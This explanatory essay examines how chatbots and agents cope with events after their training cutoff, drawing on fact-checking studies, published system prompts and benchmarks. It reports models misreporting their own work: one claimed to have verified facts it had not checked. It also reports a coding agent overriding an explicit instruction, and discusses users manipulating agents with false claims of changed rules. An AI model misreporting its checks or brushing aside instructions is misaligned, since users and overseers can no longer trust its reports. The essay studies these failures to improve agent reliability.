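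The last row of the table depends on when the model searches. An empty search is good evidence against a capture that would have been in the news for half a day, but poor evidence in the first hours. Trump did not announce this operation until hours after the attack. A model that searches between the attack and the announcement should report that it has found no confirmation yet.

### Confirming things that never happened

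Chatbots also make the opposite error. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models gave it misinformation, both before and after it published articles on the claims. The failures after publication are more worrying because a correction could by then be found through a search.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, has measured this error for longer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that the rate at which chatbots spread false information doubled between August 2024 and August 2025. During that year, developers gave their chatbots web access and updated them to decline fewer questions. Axios notes that both changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate on some questions but also amplified misinformation. More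 searching should therefore reduce denials like ChatGPT's, but it can add false confirmations if the model doesn't evaluate the results carefully.

The Decoder gives the August 2025 rates for individual chatbots. Perplexity repeated false claims in 46.67% of cases, ChatGPT in 40%, Gemini in 16.67% and Claude in 10%. These are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so each rate is probably based on about 30 prompts. If so, Gemini repeated false claims on only two more prompts than Claude.

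The gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity and the other two chatbots is harder to dismiss. ChatGPT and Perplexity denied a true claim in January, and of the four, they had also accepted false claims most often in NewsGuard's August test. They seem to have been overconfident both in accepting claims and in rejecting them, rather than simply too sceptical, since scepticism should have helped them on NewsGuard's test. However, the companies may have changed their models between August and January.

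Many fake images of Maduro's capture also circulated, even though the capture was real. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* examined viral pictures of armed guards escorting him across an airfield. A watermark detector showed that Google's AI tools had made some of them. PolitiFact found more fake images, including a supposed celebration in Venezuela with inaccurate flags.

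A model that recognised these fakes should not have concluded that the whole story was a hoax, because people make fake pictures of real events as well as invented ones. A model that finds a fake should discard that picture and leave its estimate of whether the event happened roughly unchanged.

### When someone claims that the rules have changed

If a model believed every report of change, anyone could control it by claiming that the world, the date or a policy was now different. Attackers have already found ways to exploit models' confusion about dates. An agent therefore has to stay open to real changes without believing every claim of one. It helps to ask what the person making the claim would gain if the agent believed it.

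In the Maduro example, the factor of 500 was so high partly because users gain little by inventing a captured president. A customer who tells a shop's agent that the refund limit went up yesterday may have a reason to lie. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the limit went up, that half of all customers would mention it if it had, and that 10% would claim it anyway if it hadn't, because they want the money. The claim is then only five times as likely when it is true, so it raises the odds from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 5%. The agent should therefore believe the customer much less than a chatbot should believe a user who reports Maduro's capture, even though a new refund limit is a far more ordinary event.

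*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. It gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the companies and individuals who build products on Claude and usually write the system prompt), and then to users. It gives no authority to search results, shared documents or tool output, so Claude should treat any instructions in them as information.

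This ranking is about who may tell Claude what to do, and it doesn't work as a ranking of who is right about the world:

- A system prompt is the proper place to announce a new refund limit, because the operator sets the limit. It is a weaker source on current events, since the operator may have written it months ago. A date that software inserts automatically is an exception.
- A user can watch the news and look at a calendar, and usually has no reason to lie about either. The agent still can't check any of it from the user's words alone.
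- Tool output is hard for a user to forge. A search tool shows fairly reliably what a page contains, but strangers wrote the page. Askell and colleagues suggest trusting a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and being sceptical of low-quality websites.
- Independent news pages are the best evidence about public events, provided that they really are independent. The Decoder mentions 966 AI-generated news sites that NewsGuard had flagged, many with bland names that imitate real outlets. Ten such pages may have a single author.

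Good evidence about the world also isn't permission. An accurate article about a new refund law can't raise the shop's refund limit, but it may be a good reason for the agent to ask the operator whether the limit has changed.

Askell and colleagues add that Claude should be warier of a message that tries to loosen its limits than of one that tightens them. If text in the user's turn claims to come from the operator and asks Claude not to swear, Claude can simply comply, because it would do that for any user. This makes sense for swearing, but when an agent takes actions, tightening is safe only if doing less would do little harm. An agent that becomes more cautious because it believes a false report of a product recall might cancel a hospital's order.

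The system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 allows Claude to reproduce song lyrics first published before 1929, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the song's date rather than the user's claim. This works because a song's publication date never changes, so Claude's knowledge of it can't become outdated. Claude would repeat Gemini's mistake if it applied the same policy to today's date.

### Anthropic's rule for events after the cutoff

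Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, also contains a rule for claims that Claude can't check. Each part of the rule deals with a different failure.

It begins by giving the model its cutoff, the end of June 2026, after which it "can't answer reliably". This is useful because models' estimates of their own cutoffs are inaccurate, usually too early. But a single date doesn't show that the model's knowledge thins out gradually before it. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* has the same rule with a cutoff of the end of January 2026. Maduro was captured four weeks before that date, so Opus 4.7's training data should cover the capture, but probably with much less text than it has about events a year earlier.

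The next clause asks Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would when talking to someone from the present, which the prompt represents with a placeholder that software replaces with the current date and time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the date appears nowhere else in the prompt. He thinks its position near the end makes sense for caching, in which a provider saves money by reusing its processing of the unchanged text at the start.

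This clause is the best part of the rule, because it gives the model a sensible way to think about the gap. An informed person from June who arrived in December would expect to have missed six months of news. They would not assume an unfamiliar story was fiction, and they would know which things rarely change.

The clauses after that cover particular kinds of question. If an event may have happened after the cutoff, Claude often can't know either way and should tell the user so. For current facts such as who holds an office, it should give its latest information, note that this may be out of date, and point to web search. The name it gives is probably right, so it is useful to the user, but without the warning they might not realize it could be wrong.

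Claude should also admit when it isn't certain of something it recalls. It must flag any web address, figure or name that it uses but can't verify, and if it has no real basis for one, it should say it doesn't know. These instructions concern invented details more than outdated ones, but they would have ruled out Perplexity's remark about "official records".

The instruction most relevant to the Maduro question is that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without search. A chatbot that followed this instruction in January would have avoided both ChatGPT's error and the error of believing the user.

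The "neither confirms nor denies" clause is a crude guide to confidence, though, because it treats a claim that the US midterm elections took place in November 2026 the same way as a claim that aliens landed that month. An informed person from June would think the first almost certain and the second absurd. When the two clauses conflict, the one about the informed person gives the better answer, and "neither confirms nor denies" is best kept for claims that are in doubt.

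The rule ends with an instruction to point out wherever Claude's knowledge "could be superseded" and to direct the person to web search. This could apply to almost anything Claude knows, but the preceding sentence limits mentions of the cutoff to when they are relevant. How often Claude warns people will depend on how it balances the two instructions. Claude also has to recognise when a question involves something that may have changed, which is much harder when the user doesn't mention a change.

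### Later versions and exceptions

The version of 9 November 2026 for Claude Opus 5 has nearly the same rule, with a cutoff of the end of May. It leaves out the sentences about unverifiable figures and names, so Anthropic evidently doesn't use the same text for all its models.

The previous Opus 5 prompt, from 30 October, also contained a notice about events after the model's cutoff. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The notice says that Claude knows about these events only from the prompt, and that it should confirm them if asked and check for newer information when it can search.

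Without the notice, a user who asked about the suspension might have received a reply like the one ChatGPT gave Barrett. Fable 5.1's prompt contains a similar correction with higher stakes. It directs people with eating disorders to a different helpline because the one Claude might otherwise suggest has closed permanently. Such notices work well for a few changes that a developer can expect users to ask about, but they can't cover the news in general, and somebody has to remove them when they go out of date.

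### How the constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec treat uncertainty

Askell and colleagues list limited knowledge of the world, or of the setting a model is working in, among the main reasons models behave unsafely, alongside harmful values and a lack of wisdom. On this view, outdated knowledge is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, even when an agent has good intentions.

They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in unforeseen situations. They accept rules where errors are severe, where judgement may be unreliable, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. The cutoff rule meets at least the second condition, since models have shown poor judgement about dates. Applying its clause about the informed person still requires much judgement.

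OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty, controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). This list is broader than Anthropic's cutoff rule and more relevant to agents that take actions. But a general call for uncertainty doesn't specify when a model should be uncertain, and a model with stale knowledge may be fully confident. Anthropic's rule supplies a cutoff and a current date, from which the model can work out that it should be uncertain.

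The commentator Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, reproduces the headings of an early 2025 version of the spec with the authority level of each. Avoiding factual errors has user-level authority. "Express uncertainty" and the heading on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions rank lower, as guidelines, the type of instruction that context overrides most easily.

OpenAI published the October version more than two months before ChatGPT gave Barrett its flat denial, so a written principle doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Claude's better answer that day doesn't prove that Anthropic's rule works either, because it was one question, and Claude may have got it right only because it searched.

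### Where the rules don't apply

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text for current models is one version of the prompt, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is on. The public can therefore read how Claude should answer when it can't look something up, but not how it should decide whether to look. The Tow Center blamed that decision for ChatGPT's denial.

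An earlier prompt gives part of an answer. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Prompts* told Claude Opus 4.7 to use a tool that could supply missing information before asking the person for it, and to search again if the first results were not what it needed. Searching before asking is reasonable for public facts, which a search can settle without taking up anyone's time. It helps less with a company's private rules, which may not be written down anywhere.

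The prompts also don't apply to Anthropic's API, which developers use to build their own products on Claude. A repair shop's ordering agent built on the API has only the prompt its developer wrote. If that prompt leaves out the date, the agent has to guess it, and if it contains no rule about the cutoff, the agent has only the habits it learned in training. Willison adds that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for its coding agent, Claude Code, or its office agent, Claude Cowork. These may well contain similar rules, but outsiders can't check.

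An agent can also lose the rule when it delegates. Askell and colleagues write that when Claude sends instructions to copies of itself, it acts as their operator or user. The copies start without the date and any changes it has learned of unless it or the surrounding software passes them on. Anthropic also wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

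The cutoff rule is also a rule for conversation. Under it, Claude should express doubt and suggest a search, which is enough when a person reads the answer and decides what to do. An agent that has to place an order by five o'clock can't just say it doesn't know whether the supplier still exists. It has to check, order anyway or wait, and the rule doesn't specify which.

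## Changes that the user's request does not mention

Barrett's question about Maduro named the event that the chatbots had missed, but most requests don't mention what has changed. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) describes a request to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for a five-day itinerary in Normandy. The model recommended the Bayeux Tapestry Museum as an afternoon stop, although the museum was closed for renovation. The model had a working search tool but didn't check whether the museum was open.

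The museum's closure is easy to find. Bayeux Tapestry Museum's *A new museum by 2027* gives 31 August 2025 as the closing date and October 2027 as the target for the new building. The local tourist office, Bayeux Bessin Tourisme, has a notice about the closure at the top of *Medieval Normandy*, its page on the region's medieval sights. When the researchers asked Gemini whether the museum would be open, it reported the closure and suggested alternatives.

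A traveller who asks for an itinerary wants places that are open, but hardly anyone would think to say so. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) studies requirements like this, which users expect an agent to meet but don't state. One of its examples is a request to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment, when the phone may still need to let emergency contacts through. In the Normandy case, the model also assumed, without stating it, that the museum was still open. Even a model that reread its answer for doubtful statements could have missed this, because the assumption wasn't written in the itinerary.

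Removing the museum from the list may not fix the plan, because someone going to Normandy mainly to see the Bayeux Tapestry might prefer a different trip. The tapestry is on show at the British Museum in London until 11 July 2027, according to the Museums Association's *First look at the British Museum's Bayeux Tapestry exhibition*.

### Two questions about each change

Phukan and colleagues turned this comparison into a benchmark called BlindToChange. For each recent change, a model gets a direct question about whether the old fact still holds and an indirect request that never mentions the change but has different right answers because of it.

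For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. The direct question is whether he is alive. In the indirect request, someone compiling an anthology on the history of programming languages wants to know which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword. Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. The direct question is whether she holds the post, and the indirect request is for leaders of European capitals who could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities.

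The definition is precise. Let A(q; K) be the set of valid answers to a question q when the state of the world is K. A change from K_old to K_new affects the question if

A(q; K_old) ≠ A(q; K_new)

A question affected by a change is direct if the user asks outright which fact holds, and indirect otherwise. The benchmark uses only indirect requests for recommendations, in which one person was eligible before the change but not after it.

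Pairing the questions separates the ability to find a change from the ability to look for it and use it without being asked. Most search tests mix the two. If a model fails both questions, the information may be hard to find. If it fails only the indirect request, it could have found the change but didn't look, or didn't use what it found. BrowseComp, a popular test of search agents, has questions whose answers are very hard to find, but each question states exactly what to look for.

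Recommendations are also simple to score. The request for a foreword writer has many good answers, but any answer that proposes inviting Hoare is wrong. The judge, a language model, therefore only has to check whether the response recommends the person who is no longer eligible. It accepts historical mentions, and it accepts a former mayor if the response doesn't treat them as still in office. One of the researchers labelled 400 of these responses without seeing the verdicts and agreed with the judge on 396.

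### Why the model must make the mistake three times first

A model might leave Hoare out because it happened to pick other people. To rule this out, the researchers first ran every request three times on each model with search off, and kept a request for a model only if the model recommended the ineligible person all three times. The changes happened after the models' published cutoffs, so these trials show roughly what each model would have recommended before the change. If the model then leaves the person out when search is on, it has probably found the change.

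Three trials can't guarantee this, because a model that names someone half the time still has a one in eight chance of passing. But the paper's figures show roughly how often luck produced a correct answer. On 200 requests about deaths, Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort ran no search for 113 and got 71 right overall. It got 80.5% of the 87 requests where it did search right, which is 70, so it avoided the dead person without searching in only about one of the 113. The filter therefore seems to work well. However, these 200 requests had passed it for five different models, so the people in them were unusually obvious choices, and lucky answers may be more common on other requests.

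It also means the scores describe a deliberately difficult set of requests. Claude Opus 4.7 kept only 935 of the 10,390 candidate requests about deaths, or 9%. Failing 31% of a sample from these doesn't mean that it recommends a dead person in response to 31% of ordinary requests.

### The events and the models

The changes come from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Phukan and colleagues took 2,078 deaths and 751 ended terms of office from February to June 2026, all involving people with an English Wikipedia article. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote five requests for each event. When it was tested itself, it kept far more of these requests than any other model (30% of those about deaths), presumably because it had written requests to which its own first answer was the person in question.

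The researchers tested eight models on up to 200 requests of each type, with one request per event. They used two search set-ups. The first used the developer's own search tool and default instructions, where available, which is closest to what users get. The second used the same search tool for every model, which let the researchers record each search and its results.

They also ran the models at low and high reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. For most models, "low" meant no reasoning.

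### How much accuracy fell

With the developers' own search, accuracy on deaths fell by a median of 40.5 percentage points at low effort and 27.5 points at high effort when the request didn't mention the change. For ended terms of office, the median falls were 18.7 and 15.0 points.

| Model, with its developer's search | Deaths, asked directly (high effort) | Deaths, not mentioned (low → high effort) | Offices, not mentioned (low → high effort) |
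|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 57.5% → 92.0% | 76.5% → 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 54.0% → 87.5% | 60.0% → 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 30.0% → 72.5% | 34.0% → 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 58.5% → 69.0% | 84.6% → 85.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 58.5% → 64.5% | 64.5% → 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 32.5% → 34.5% | 68.7% → 72.2% |

At high effort, most of these models could almost always find out that someone had died when asked directly, but only GPT-5.4 came within ten points of that score when it had to decide to check on its own. Accuracy fell in every case except Qwen3.7-Max at low effort, and that exception occurred only because the model answered just 21% of the direct questions correctly.

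In the shared set-up, GPT-5.4 improved the most with more effort, and its accuracy on unmentioned deaths rose from 35.5% to 94.5%. At low effort it didn't search on 58.5% of the requests in the set common to five models. At high effort it searched on 97.5% of requests about deaths, with a median of 16 searches for each. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), was 78.5% accurate at both effort levels.

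Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of a model that searches well but often doesn't search. In the shared set-up, it ran no searches on 68% of requests about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort, while no other model failed to search on more than 8% at high effort. When it ran at least two searches, it was right 79% of the time at low effort and 78% at high effort, close to the median of 82% for the other models. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 4.7 may have searched more on easier requests, but it suggests that the model's main problem was not searching.

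The system prompt in the shared set-up gave the current date and the model's training cutoff, and told the model to search before answering if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. Many developers would try this remedy first, and it goes further than Anthropic's rule for chats without search, but at low effort Opus 4.7 still ran no search on most requests involving deaths. A model can follow such an instruction only if it detects that its answer depends on a fact that might have changed. For example, someone looking for a foreword writer seems to be asking about programming languages, not about who is alive.

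### Newer models need newer events

Developers have already replaced some of these models. Anthropic now describes Opus 4.7 as "from an earlier generation" and lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among its current models. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.4 to the models announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The same events can't test the newer models fairly. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the cutoff of Claude Opus 5, so only the June events would be new to it, and none would be new to Fable 5.2, which has a June cutoff. A model that avoided recommending Hoare might simply remember that he died. The benchmark is built automatically, so the researchers can replace the events with later ones. Until somebody runs a newer set, how much the current models have improved will remain unknown. Their scores on ordinary search tests can't show this, because Opus 4.7 was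 also among the best models on those tests.

### Why models check offices more often than deaths

Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because offices change hands routinely. The search records are consistent with this, since every model was more likely to search for offices than for deaths at both levels of effort.

The wording of the requests may also contribute. In the published examples, some requests about offices specify "current" leaders, and the shared system prompt told models to interpret that word relative to today's date. None of the example requests about deaths specifies living people. Developers also draw attention to offices. Anthropic told Opus 4.7 in its chat apps that its knowledge might be outdated, and gave the status of elected officials as the example. That prompt probably played no part in these tests, but models trained on similar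 examples may learn to allow for changes in who holds office and not for much else.

### Four ways to miss a change

The researchers sorted the failures in the shared set-up by how far the model got towards discovering the change.

In the most common type of failure, none of the model's searches could have revealed the change. Qwen3.7-Max, at high effort, recommended commissioning a new work from David Hockney, who had died on 11 June 2026. It had run four searches, all about artists who paint landscapes on iPads. The results described his work and an auction from October 2025, and gave no reason to think he had died. Failures like this, including those with no search at all, made up at least 75% of failures on deaths in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort level.

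A model can also search for a related fact and miss the change itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was preparing to recommend the German filmmaker Alexander Kluge, who had died in March, and searched for whether his television company was still active in 2025. It was, and the model described Kluge as "still extraordinarily active". In the same task, the model had searched for whether another director, Edgar Reitz, was still alive, but it did not do this for Kluge. Searching for related facts can mislead a model after a recent change, because most results date from before the change and appear to confirm the old fact.

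Sometimes a model checks whether something has changed but gets outdated results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched to see whether Ed Iskenderian, a pioneer of hot-rod engines, was alive, but it included "2025" in the search. He had died in February 2026, and the results were about his 103rd and 104th birthdays. The model then told the user that it had verified everyone's current status and that Iskenderian was "now 105". He would have turned 105 in July 2026, so the model had worked out his age from the correct date while searching for news from the wrong year. The models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied behaved similarly, in that they could state the right year and still write as if it were an earlier one.

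Finally, a model may find the change and ignore it. GLM-5.1 recommended the former quarterback Craig Morton for a museum project after a search returned a headline announcing his death. Qwen3.7-Max read that Viktor Orbán had been prime minister of Hungary "from 2010 to 2026" and still listed him as prime minister. Phukan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which new evidence in the context affected a model's answer less when the model was more familiar with the person or thing. If that pattern holds here, this benchmark should provoke the error often, since it includes only people whom the model already recommends reliably.

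For ended terms of office, the four types of failure were more evenly spread. Unrelated searches and searches close to the change together made up half of the failures in the median case. The split between these two is less certain than their total, because the human check matched the automatic sorting on only 81% of the office failures, compared with 98% for deaths.

### Why more reasoning helped

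Raising reasoning effort from low to high improved accuracy mainly by reducing failures in which the model ran no relevant search. On deaths, accuracy rose by an average of 28.1 points across seven models, while these failures fell by 28.9 points. On offices, accuracy rose by 9.4 points and these failures fell by 9.1. No other type of failure changed by more than 5 points for any model.

So almost all of the improvement came from models looking for changes they had not searched for at low effort. More reasoning did not make them much better at phrasing searches or accepting the results. Kimi K2.6 also fits this explanation, because it already had few failures from not searching at low effort and so had little to gain.

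The three open-weight models beat GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort because they searched more often. On the common set of requests about deaths, they scored between 60% and 78.5%, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4 and 35.5% for Gemini. They skipped searching on at most 30% of requests, about half as often as GPT-5.4 and Gemini did. At high effort, GPT-5.4 came first with 90.5%.

### The cost of checking everything

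If models fail because they don't check, an obvious remedy is to tell them to check everything. The paper gives a sample instruction: "Before finalizing your answer, verify the facts it relies on." The researchers expect this to help but did not test it, and they think the checking would become laborious. The agent must list its assumptions, including those its answer doesn't state, and check each one for every candidate. Whenever a candidate fails, the agent must find a replacement and check that too.

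A rough calculation shows how many checks are added by having to replace unsuitable candidates. Suppose a user wants five names, each recommendation depends on four facts, and each fact independently has a 14% chance of being out of date. If all the facts held, the agent would need 20 checks. But a candidate passes all four checks with probability 0.86⁴, or about 55%, so the agent has to go through about nine candidates to find five good ones. If it drops each unsuitable candidate at the first failed check, it needs about 30 checks in total.

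That is only 50% more, and GPT-5.4 already ran 16 searches on a typical request about a death. Checking everything on a shortlist looks practical when the answer matters. But a five-day itinerary with 20 stops would need 80 checks before any replacements, and a new stop can change the route, which affects which trains and opening hours matter for the rest of the day.

Some checks also take little extra work. An agent that opened the Bayeux tourist office's page for any reason would see the closure notice, and it could check a whole set of candidates against one list of recent deaths.

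But the calculation assumes that the agent already knows which four facts to check, and drawing up that list seems to be harder than checking them. The models in the shared set-up had instructions to search whenever a fact might have changed, yet when they failed on deaths, it was mostly because they never considered whether the person was alive. A general instruction to verify facts might fail for the same reason. Telling the agent to write down what must be true of each candidate before it answers would be a better test of the idea.

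### Deciding what to check first

Phukan and colleagues propose checking selectively, based on how likely an assumption is to be out of date and how much the answer depends on it. In the Normandy itinerary, the location of the landing beaches hasn't changed, so checking it would be a waste. A ticket price has probably changed, but the mistake would cost the traveller only a few euros. The museum is less likely to have closed than to have raised its prices, but if it has closed, the traveller loses an afternoon, so the agent should check that first. In general, a check is worth making when the chance of an error multiplied by its harm outweighs the time and effort of checking.

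Models already seem to follow the first half of this rule, since they check whether someone still holds an office more often than whether that person has died. The researchers argue that this isn't enough, because a death, though rare, rules out every recommendation that involves the person.

They are right about the harm, but death was also not rare for many people in the benchmark. Hockney was 88 and Iskenderian was 104, and the requests often asked for "veteran" figures. A man of 85 has roughly a one in ten chance of dying within a year. If an agent's knowledge is eighteen months old, the formula for stale facts gives a 14% chance that he has died, and if the agent recommends five such people, there is a 53% chance that at least one of them is dead. An agent that estimated the risk for the particular person, instead of for people in general, would have had good reason to check even before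 considering the harm a mistake could do.

The researchers suggest training agents to decide when to search, using a reward that balances accuracy against how much they search. A reward for accuracy alone could teach agents to search unnecessarily.

### When checking one's own assumptions is not enough

However well an agent prioritizes its checks, it can check only the assumptions it thinks of. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where to go on safari next month. A drought around a popular reserve has driven the animals elsewhere. A careful agent confirms that the reserve is open and recommends it, although the user would see far more wildlife at a reserve the agent never considered.

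Someone who knows about a drought can easily work out that wildlife sightings on a safari will be poor. It is much harder to start from the safari and think of everything that could spoil it, such as drought, disease, fire or a new fence. The agent would have to search for each possibility, and most searches would find nothing.

The researchers therefore also recommend continual learning, which means training a model on new material after its release. A model that had learned about the drought would start with better assumptions and wouldn't need to guess what might have gone wrong. It wouldn't have to remember the details, since it could search for those. Even a vague memory that an election was coming, or that somebody was seriously ill, could prompt it to check the right thing. The developer would also pay for the training once, while searching adds a cost to every request.

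Regular training would prevent many of the errors. If it cut the age of a model's knowledge from eighteen months to two months, the chance that at least one of the five 85-year-olds had died since the model's last update would fall from 53% to 8%. The agent would still have to check for the remaining changes, so the researchers expect developers to combine regular training with checks by the agent.

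It is less clear whether training would also teach a model to act on the consequences. Besides practical obstacles such as the loss of older knowledge, Phukan and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Goyal (2025) in which models memorised new facts but still failed indirect questions about them. A model could similarly learn of the drought and go on recommending the reserve. Putting recent news in the context would be cheaper than retraining, but it has a similar weakness. Kalra and colleagues (2026), whom the paper also cites, compared ways of updating a model through its weights and through its context. No method succeeded at every one of the six abilities they tested, which included recognising that an update matters when the request only hints at it.

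## Coding agents and software that has changed

An agent planning a trip has to remember to check whether a museum is still open. A coding agent, which writes and edits software, often has an easier job because its project records what it depends on. Nearly every program uses libraries, packages of ready-made code that other people write and keep changing. A file called the manifest lists a project's libraries and often fixes, or "pins", the exact version of each.

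Software is a good test of how agents handle outdated knowledge. Every version of a library has a public release date, so researchers can tell which changes came after a model's training cutoff. They can also run the agent's code on the right version instead of using another model to grade it. Outdated code often fails visibly. For example, SciPy, a library for scientific computing, used to include a function called `scipy.histogram`, and code that calls it on a recent version stops with an error.

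### An instruction the agent explained away

Microsoft is replacing the tool that developers use to start a new project for SharePoint, its document-sharing platform. The old tool is a generator that runs on a program called Yeoman, and the new one is a standalone command-line tool, the SPFx CLI. Before releasing it widely, the team tested whether coding agents would use it. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) reports that the agent ignored the new tool and wrote the Yeoman command from memory. When the testers explicitly told it to use the new tool, it treated the instruction as imprecise and used the old one again.

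The agent used its outdated knowledge to interpret the instruction, so the correction had no effect. An agent that merely hadn't heard of the new tool could have learned of it from the instruction. The name "SPFx CLI" made this misreading easier because it could describe any command-line tool for the platform, including the one the agent already knew.

In one evaluation, the model considered the possibility that a standalone tool had come out, but dismissed it because the established tool was the standard approach. Microsoft calls this a rational inference from the training data. That seems too generous, since the data can't include a tool released after the cutoff. The model had also identified what it needed to check, and could have done so with a quick search or a single command.

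The account doesn't identify the model or give the number of runs, so it can't show how common the error is. It attributes the error to the old tool having ten years of tutorials and forum answers, while the new one had about six months' worth. Its main proposed remedy is an instruction file that gives the agent the new command and forbids the old one by name.

*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) provides some support for that remedy. Updating the instruction files of four coding agents raised the rate at which they took the newly required action by an average of 23 percentage points. Agents with the old files had often seen the required term in their own command output, but even in those cases the new file raised one model's rate by 19 points. An agent can apparently see the right answer in a project and still need to be told that it applies.

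### Telling a model the version number

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study of this problem, led by Chong Wang in 2024, in which models used deprecated functions at a rate of 25% to 38%. A deprecated function is one that a library's developers advise against using and may remove. Later studies have tested whether a model can write code for a particular version of a library when the prompt names that version.

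*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) contains 328 Python problems, each specifying a version of one of 26 libraries. Hidden tests run the model's code on that version. Most of the large commercial models solved 48% to 51% of the problems, and Gemini 3 Flash, added later, solved 55.2%. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, and the researchers chose them so that most of the models would have seen them in training. The models have learned several versions of each library and mix them up, so outdated knowledge is not the main difficulty here.

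*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on about 124,000 questions covering 29 versions of three Python libraries. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on functions that stayed the same in every version and 86.1 on functions that appeared, disappeared or changed. Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4.

In one of the tasks, the model had to fill in a missing function call in real code. Adding a description of what the function does raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but adding the version number as well made almost no difference. The description also tells the model what the programmer was trying to do, which the code alone may leave unclear, so the first result is weaker evidence that documentation helps than Cipollone and colleagues suggest. The second result is harder to dismiss, because the version number still added less than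 three points when three models were allowed to reason before answering.

The gap between stable and changing functions was widest for the most recent versions. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how much code people had written for each version by the time of training, which agrees with Microsoft's explanation. The training cutoff doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the gap also widened for GPT-5.5, whose knowledge runs to December 2025, later than every version in the test. The cutoff also matters, though. For models whose cutoff fell among the tested releases, scores on changing functions dropped by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

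Sonnet 4.6 also had a web search tool for 16,444 of these prompts, all of which stated the version, but it never searched. This result probably overstates the problem, because the prompt told the model to output only the missing code, and most of the functions in question had never changed. Claude Opus 4.7 also often failed to search for deaths.

### Putting the documentation in front of the model

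If a model won't look something up, its developer can add the documentation to the context. Ashik and colleagues tested how well this works using 270 changes, all released after December 2023, to eight Python libraries. The 11 models they tested had earlier cutoffs, so the prompt usually contradicted or went beyond what the model had learned. Each model had to write a short example that used the changed function correctly.

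One prompt contained only a brief description of the change, and another added the full documentation. A third also told the model to reason first and then check its own code against the documentation, a step known as self-reflection. The researchers measured how many examples used the change at least partly, and how many of those ran. The last column below shows the second figure recalculated for all 2,970 examples, including those that didn't use the change.

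| What the model received | Used the change | Ran, out of those | Ran, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| Both, with reasoning and self-reflection | 95% | 74% | 67% |

The documentation made the biggest difference. The last step raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points, mostly due to self-reflection. Ashik and colleagues report this as a gain of about 11%, which is the relative increase. Larger models used the changes more often, but their code was not consistently more likely to run.

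Models had more trouble with changed parameters, the settings that a function accepts, than with replaced or entirely new functions. They would call the right function but ignore the change to its parameters. GPT-4o mini called NumPy's older function `unique` instead of the new `unique_values`, and used the new function's name for the variable that held the result.

These percentages probably understate what current agents can do. CodeLlama dates from 2023, and in the best condition, 48% of the failures to run had nothing to do with the library change. Documentation also helped newer models in GitChameleon 2.0, where GPT-4.1 rose from 48.5% to 58.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 59.4%. The search system in that experiment found only about half of the relevant pages, so better retrieval might have raised the scores further.

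### What an error message adds

Misra and colleagues got larger gains by showing each model the result of running its code on one visible test and letting it try again. They then scored the new code on the hidden tests. GPT-4.1 mini rose from 44.2% to 68%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 48.8% to 65.9%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without any test result was much less reliable, and OpenAI's o1 fell from 51.2% to 41.2%. An error message gives the model information about the installed library that reasoning alone does not.

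Agents also did better when they could run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. The sandbox helped in eight of nine combinations of model and search tool. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DuckDuckGo improved from 41.7% to 55.3%.

Real errors may help less than the benchmark's did, because some of its tests give the correction outright, including which new parameters to use. Scores also rose more on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, which suggests that models were partly fixing the specific mistakes the visible tests revealed and leaving related ones in place.

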